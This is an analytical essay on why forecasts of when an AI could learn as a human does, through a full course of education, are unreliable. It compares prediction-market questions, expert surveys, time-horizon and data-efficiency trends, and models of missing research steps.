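A tester could spend decades on the full test and find that its result made no practical difference. Dwarkesh Patel makes the economic version of this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, even though he thinks models learn far less efficiently than people. He imagines a person who has to read every public program on the website GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would train such a person, who would be old before starting work and could then take on only one project at a time. A model can do that reading quickly, and its developers can spread the cost over billions of sessions. If teaching a skill cost $100 million and customers used it a billion times, the training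 would add ten cents to the cost of each use.

Most office work consists of common tasks, and developers can train models on these before anyone needs them done. On this view, it matters very little that an accountant could have learned the same task from one example. The physics results suggest the same is true of some much rarer skills, since a laboratory that gets a day's worth of expert calculation for $3 has no reason to care how many papers the model was trained on.

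The argument depends on how much of a job developers can prepare for. Dwarkesh Patel thinks some jobs, including software engineering, bring problems every day that are quite unlike the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. The problem is clearer in robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work on their own.

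The successes in mathematics may not carry over either. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI has shown some signs of wider ability. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes how GPT-6.2 Astra identified who made an unsigned sketchbook in 1808. Mark Humphries, the historian who set it the task, confirmed the match, partly from the handwriting. But that question had a definite answer in existing records. John Sous, one of the Yale physicists, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but says it isn't clear whether it can run research from beginning to end.

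The objection is therefore strong against using the whole-course test to predict which jobs AI will change, since a system can fail at the first stage and still transform mathematics. The objection is weaker where data are scarce and the task keeps changing, because a learner that needs a thousand examples is of little use when only ten exist. Even if human-like learning is unnecessary, nobody knows whether a machine is capable of it, so the original question remains open.

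According to Dwarkesh Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. A system that could never pass the whole-course test itself might then design one that does. Patel leaves open whether systems that need more data than humans do to learn can find such a method.

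## Why dates for reaching it are unreliable

People will want to know when automated researchers might find a more efficient way to learn. Forecasters have published many dates for human-level AI, from the late 2020s to the next century. None of these dates is for passing a whole-course test, and there is no obvious way to work out that date from them.

The lack of a well-supported date doesn't mean the event is far off. Geologists can't name the year of the next large earthquake on a fault, but it could happen tomorrow. A forecast that no machine will learn as a human does before 2060 needs evidence, just as a forecast that one will by 2030 does.

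The course takes thirty years, so a learner that started now could not finish before the mid-2050s without a faster simulated world. This limits only when somebody could demonstrate the ability. A machine might have it long before then, and partial results might convince most observers.

### What the forecasts are about

Metaculus, an online platform where people predict future events, has two long-running questions about general AI. In October 2026 the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" system. More than 1,700 people had made forecasts on each question.

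The weaker question, as first worded in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four conditions. The system must do well enough in typed conversation to win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest. It must score 90% on a test of working out what the pronoun in a sentence refers to. It must beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data. And it must learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play.

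This question comes closer to measuring sample efficiency than the other large forecasts do, because it limits SAT exams and hours of play. But it allows the system to train on any amount of other mathematics and doesn't restrict what the system knows before it sees the game. A model pretrained on much of the web has also probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge would have to fail it under the SAT limit even if it did the mathematics well.

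*When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, uses the wording of the stronger Metaculus question. To qualify, a system must convince judges that it is human during a two-hour conversation in which they try to expose it. It must also build a detailed model car from instructions, average 90% on a large set of questions from many fields, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. These conditions don't limit training data or mention the system's starting state.

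Another market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, raises the possibility that a model that cannot develop new abilities for itself would meet Metaculus' criteria. Its few traders put the chance that the Metaculus question is too weak at 76%. That is only a rough opinion, because the market's creator will decide the answer by whether the qualifying system feels general enough.

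The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour, but the definition places no conditions on what went into training it.

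The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. News reports could easily drop the "if", making the forecast seem earlier than it is. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). That chance would reach 50% only when the conditional chance reached 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so a straight line between their 2050 and 2065 figures reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

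*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of researchers by AI Impacts, gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, assuming that science continues undisrupted. Respondents had little reason to imagine a machine that starts with no knowledge, because the phrase "every possible task" doesn't suggest one, even though it literally includes learning chemistry from a few years of lessons.

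The same survey gave a 50% chance that all occupations could be fully automated by 2116. A machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference seems to come from how the researchers asked the question. If two descriptions of nearly the same event produce such different answers, neither answer is a good guide to a third event the survey didn't cover.

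The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures, estimates when something narrower will arrive, an "automated coder" that could take over the programming at an AI company. A system could qualify even if it had trained on every public program in the world. The estimate also assumes that developers go as fast as is technically feasible.

Some smaller Metaculus questions are closer to learning. *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) limits practice to 30 minutes, and an older copy had a median of 29 January 2026. *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) requires the agent to finish a puzzle game on its first run, and has a median of July 2029 from only 18 forecasters. Another question is about completing the puzzle game The Talos Principle without being told that this is the goal, which would test a little self-direction.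 Each question covers a single game, and there seems to be no forecasting question about a whole education from a near-blank start.

Even dates from the same platform can seem inconsistent. Metaculus forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general AI, which they expect in September 2027. That puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their date for the first general AI. The medians come from different groups of people, so they don't have to add up, and the requirement to assemble a model car may make the "general" question harder than its name suggests. Still, it helps to check what a date refers to before quoting it.

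### What an extrapolation needs

A forecaster can also estimate a date by extending a trend. This requires repeated measurements of the same thing, a value that counts as reaching the goal, and some reason to expect the rate of progress to continue.

The research organization METR measures the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a given rate of success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If horizons double every *T* months, the time to get from a horizon *h* to a longer one *H* is:

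$$t = T \log_2 \frac{H}{h}$$

Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes 1.37 doublings, or about eight months if horizons double every six months and sixteen if they double every year. The median expert on the panel had predicted 2030 for the 8-hour mark, and the median superforecaster 2028.

Such a calculation is useful only if the target horizon is known. AI Futures anchors its estimate for the automated coder in three ways, which each author weights differently. One is coding uplift, a measure of how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* explains that the value corresponding to an automated coder is much less uncertain for uplift than for time horizons. So even for programming, which has a good series of measurements, forecasters aren't sure what time horizon to aim for. Nobody has proposed a time horizon that would correspond to having learned as a human does.

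Time horizons also measure what models can do after training. If a developer doubles the training data and the horizon rises, the model may still have learned no more efficiently. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale, has the same limitation. Tests of how well a model learns new things avoid only part of the problem, because each new model has had different pretraining. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore reflects both better learning and a better start, and extrapolating it would not show when an AI could pass the test from a near-blank start.

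A more suitable series would hold the starting state and the amount of experience constant. Atari 100k roughly does this for video games, and BabyLM does it for language. BabyLM has had four yearly rounds, but its organizers have changed the tests, limited repetition of the training text from 2025 and added languages in 2026, so the scores aren't all comparable. They could fix this by keeping one collection of text and one hidden test unchanged, running each year's best method on them, and recording how many words it needs to reach a set score. After several years, the results would show how quickly the need for data is falling.

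Current models train on at least 20,000 times as many words as a person takes in, and closing a gap of that size takes log₂(20,000), or about 14.3, halvings. The date depends almost entirely on the rate:

| Time for the data requirement to halve | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 |
| 1 year | 14 |
| 3 years | 43 |

Nobody knows which row is closest. Kim and colleagues estimated a 5.17-fold saving on 200 million tokens, which is a little over two halvings, but one project isn't enough to establish a yearly rate. The easiest savings may also come first. Savings found on small amounts of text can disappear on larger amounts, as the benefit of cellular automata did by a billion tokens.

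An AI that learned language from as few words as a child does would still have to learn much more to become a professor. BabyLM mostly tests grammar and simple understanding, and a learner could match a child at both and still be unable to follow a mathematics lesson. A forecaster would also need measurements over time of how well AIs learn from lessons, retain what they learn and choose what to study, and researchers have barely begun to collect these.

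### Missing research steps

Extending a trend also assumes that improving known methods will be enough. If the whole course requires a new idea, the date depends on when somebody has it.

Dupoux and colleagues write that "we are probably decades away from fully autonomous, broad scope learning systems". Their forecast is closer in subject to a whole-course test than any of the others. They name three obstacles: researchers study learning by observation and learning by action in separate fields, engineers rather than the systems manage the learning, and no method exists for building a self-managing learner at scale.

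These are good reasons to think the work is unfinished, but they don't show how long it will take, and the paper gives no calculation for "decades". The third obstacle looks the most time-consuming, because the proposed search needs millions of simulated lives. Cheaper computing could shorten that search. A designer might also write a good starting state by hand, as Tsividis and colleagues did for simple games. However, Dupoux and colleagues review recent methods that let models adapt while in use and consider them minor variations on a rigid system.

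Yarrow Bouchard is far more definite in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), which puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Part of the argument is a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that another scale-up of language models' reinforcement learning, as large as the one developers have already made, would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. Bouchard also points to skills with little data to imitate, such as psychotherapy, where privacy prevents most recording.

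Both arguments count against reaching human-like learning by scaling up present methods. They are little help in predicting when someone might find a better method, which by definition would need less data and perhaps less electricity. Bouchard is less certain about that timing than the headline figure suggests. In a footnote about learning from video, Bouchard admits that "we have no idea when it will be solved", and would not object to people saying the same about general intelligence.

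Having no idea is hard to square with odds of 1 in 1,000. If the chance of success were the same every year, 0.1% over seven years would imply an average wait of about 7,000 years. A low chance in the early years makes more sense if several discoveries have to come in order. Suppose that six problems remain and that each takes five years on average, with the same chance of a solution in every year of work. If researchers can work on all six at once, the chance of having solved them all after *t* years is:

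$$P_{\text{together}} = \left(1 - e^{-t/5}\right)^6$$

If each problem has to wait for the one before, the chance is:

$$P_{\text{in order}} = 1 - e^{-t/5}\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{(t/5)^k}{k!}$$

| Years from now | All six at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 74% | 8% |
| 30 | 99% | 55% |

With the same problems and the same average difficulty, the chance of success within seven years differs by a factor of nearly 60. To defend either a figure like Bouchard's or a date in the next few years, one would have to know how many problems remain, how hard they are and which depend on which.

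The LessWrong essay on sample efficiency argues that most of the pieces are already known, including learning a world model and practising inside it, getting more from each document, and using much larger networks. It concedes that some ideas are missing, mostly about how to train a world model that supports ongoing learning. It also warns that a search for better methods can take a long time. Researchers have proposed many replacements for Adam, a standard procedure for adjusting weights, but developers still use it widely more than a decade after its invention.

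One commenter compares the problem today to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, twenty years before the paper that introduced it. The ingredients seem to exist, but there is "no clear roadmap" for combining them. Another argument in the same discussion is that once somebody has a working prototype, developers could scale it up within a year, as they did in 2025 when they made reinforcement learning on checkable problems a central part of training. On this account, a prototype could be two years away or twenty, with very little sign beforehand of which.

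Human-level AI could be near even if current methods lack something fundamental. Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that they do, but he guesses that the right method could train and run a human-level machine on one consumer graphics card. If so, finding that method would be the main delay, because thousands of laboratories and hobbyists already own the hardware. His guess is as hard to test as Bouchard's odds.

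Others expect AI systems to supply the missing steps. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some experts believe that AI-driven improvements in AI development will lead to an explosion of capabilities. How much time this would save depends on how much of the work it speeds up. If the research would take people *Y* years, a share *w* of that time can't go any faster, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the total is:

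$$Y\left(w + \frac{1-w}{s}\right)$$

Suppose the research would take people 20 years and AI does its part ten times as fast. The total falls to 6.5 years if a quarter of that time can't be shortened, and to 11 years if half can't.

Part of the work suits automation well. A computer can process a lifetime's worth of text in far less than a lifetime, so automated researchers could try thousands of training methods on it. Work with children, human teachers and physical objects can't speed up in the same way. AI agents have also done better at engineering than at open-ended research. AI companies may not assign their automated researchers to this problem if training each skill with plenty of data remains profitable.

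The argument also replaces one unknown date with two other unknowns. A forecaster who relies on it must estimate when automated researchers will be good enough to find new learning methods, and how long they will then take to find them.

### How earlier dates have fared

Turing made one of the first forecasts in his 1950 paper. He expected that in about fifty years, computers with a billion binary digits of storage would imitate people so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. An ordinary home computer had roughly that much memory in 2000, but no program could hold such a conversation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists within about five years, but it did not.

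Forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 Bouchard wrote that language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field. Less than a year later, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, many with proofs that a computer can check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos came within 20 minutes of that figure before the survey closed.

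The dates researchers give in surveys have moved both later and earlier. The original Metaculus question cites an early survey in which half of the researchers gave at least an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040. The 2022 AI Impacts survey put the date for a 50% chance at 2060, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* put it at 2047 a year later. Over the same year, the date for automating all occupations moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. The early survey used different respondents and wording, but the last two were similar enough in design that such large changes are surprising.

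The Metaculus medians show the same instability. In December 2024, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was less than two years away. Two months later, the median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was spring 2030.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | October 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
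| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Until July 2026, both Metaculus dates had moved later, while the dates in the surveys of researchers had moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. By October, both Metaculus dates had moved earlier, one by about a year and the other by about two, so they no longer contrast with the surveys.

The forecast date slipped between late 2024 and July 2026 even though AI systems improved throughout that period, and the question's wording may be part of the reason. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a personal blog post, argues that the condition about Montezuma's Revenge kept the "weakly general" question open after systems had met its intent. If so, forecasters have partly been predicting when someone will choose to demonstrate a system on one old game under the right conditions.

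A median forecast that can move by two years in three months is a poor basis for a plan that depends on the year. The movement alone doesn't prove that the forecasts were unreasonable, because forecasts should change with new evidence. GPT-6 Astra appeared between July and October and may account for some of the latest change. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. It judged none of the forecasts especially reliable and concluded that they neither confirm nor rule out an early arrival.

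### What a wide forecast can still do

People have to make some decisions without a reliable date, and a rough probability is better than none. A foundation considering whether to pay for a simulated world may only need to believe that the chance of a learner passing within fifteen years is more than a few percent. A forecast that spreads its probability over many decades can support that decision. It is also a reason to avoid plans that work only if a learner passes soon or only if it takes much longer.

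On Metaculus, the middle half of the distribution for the first general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036. For the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, it runs from 2039 to 2065, even after excluding the possibility that it doesn't happen this century. The ranges don't overlap, partly because the forecasts use different definitions, and neither uses the whole-course test as its definition. A forecast of that test based on these ranges should cover at least both of them, then add the uncertainty about how the forecast events relate to the test.

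Such forecasts are also a poor way to judge a forecaster's skill. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance of a pass within ten years and another gives 30%. If no AI passes, the first person gave that outcome a 95% chance and the second gave it 70%, which is very weak evidence that the first is the better forecaster. Judging their skill requires questions that resolve sooner and more often.

A useful question could cover the first thirteen years of the course: "If an independent body runs a registered test of this kind before 1 January 2036, will any learner pass?" The terms would be:

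- **Start and conduct:** the same rules as for the full test, including the registration of every run.
- **Experience:** at most 100 million words and 70,000 waking hours in a real or simulated world.
- **Level:** at least the median score of 200 thirteen-year-olds on unpublished tests of reading, mathematics and science, and on a new subject after a week of lessons.
- **Resolution:** "yes" if a learner passes and an outside team repeats the result from the same starting state; "no" if every learner fails or no result can be repeated; void if nobody runs the test.

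The "if" separates what machines can learn from whether anyone pays for the test, whereas the question about weakly general AI combines the two. A second question would cover the chance that somebody runs the test. If that chance is 20%, and the chance that an AI passes a completed test is 10%, the chance of a demonstrated pass is 2%. Developers will probably enter only systems they expect to do well, so the 10% would describe those systems rather than AI systems in general.

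Forecasters could answer similar questions about the other stages, each assuming the learner has passed the stage before. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% for the infant stage, 40% for age thirteen, 50% for leaving school and 30% for research and teaching. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 3.6% chance of completing the course by the chosen date. If a learner then passed the infant stage, the figure would rise to 6%, even if the forecaster's estimates for the later stages did not change.
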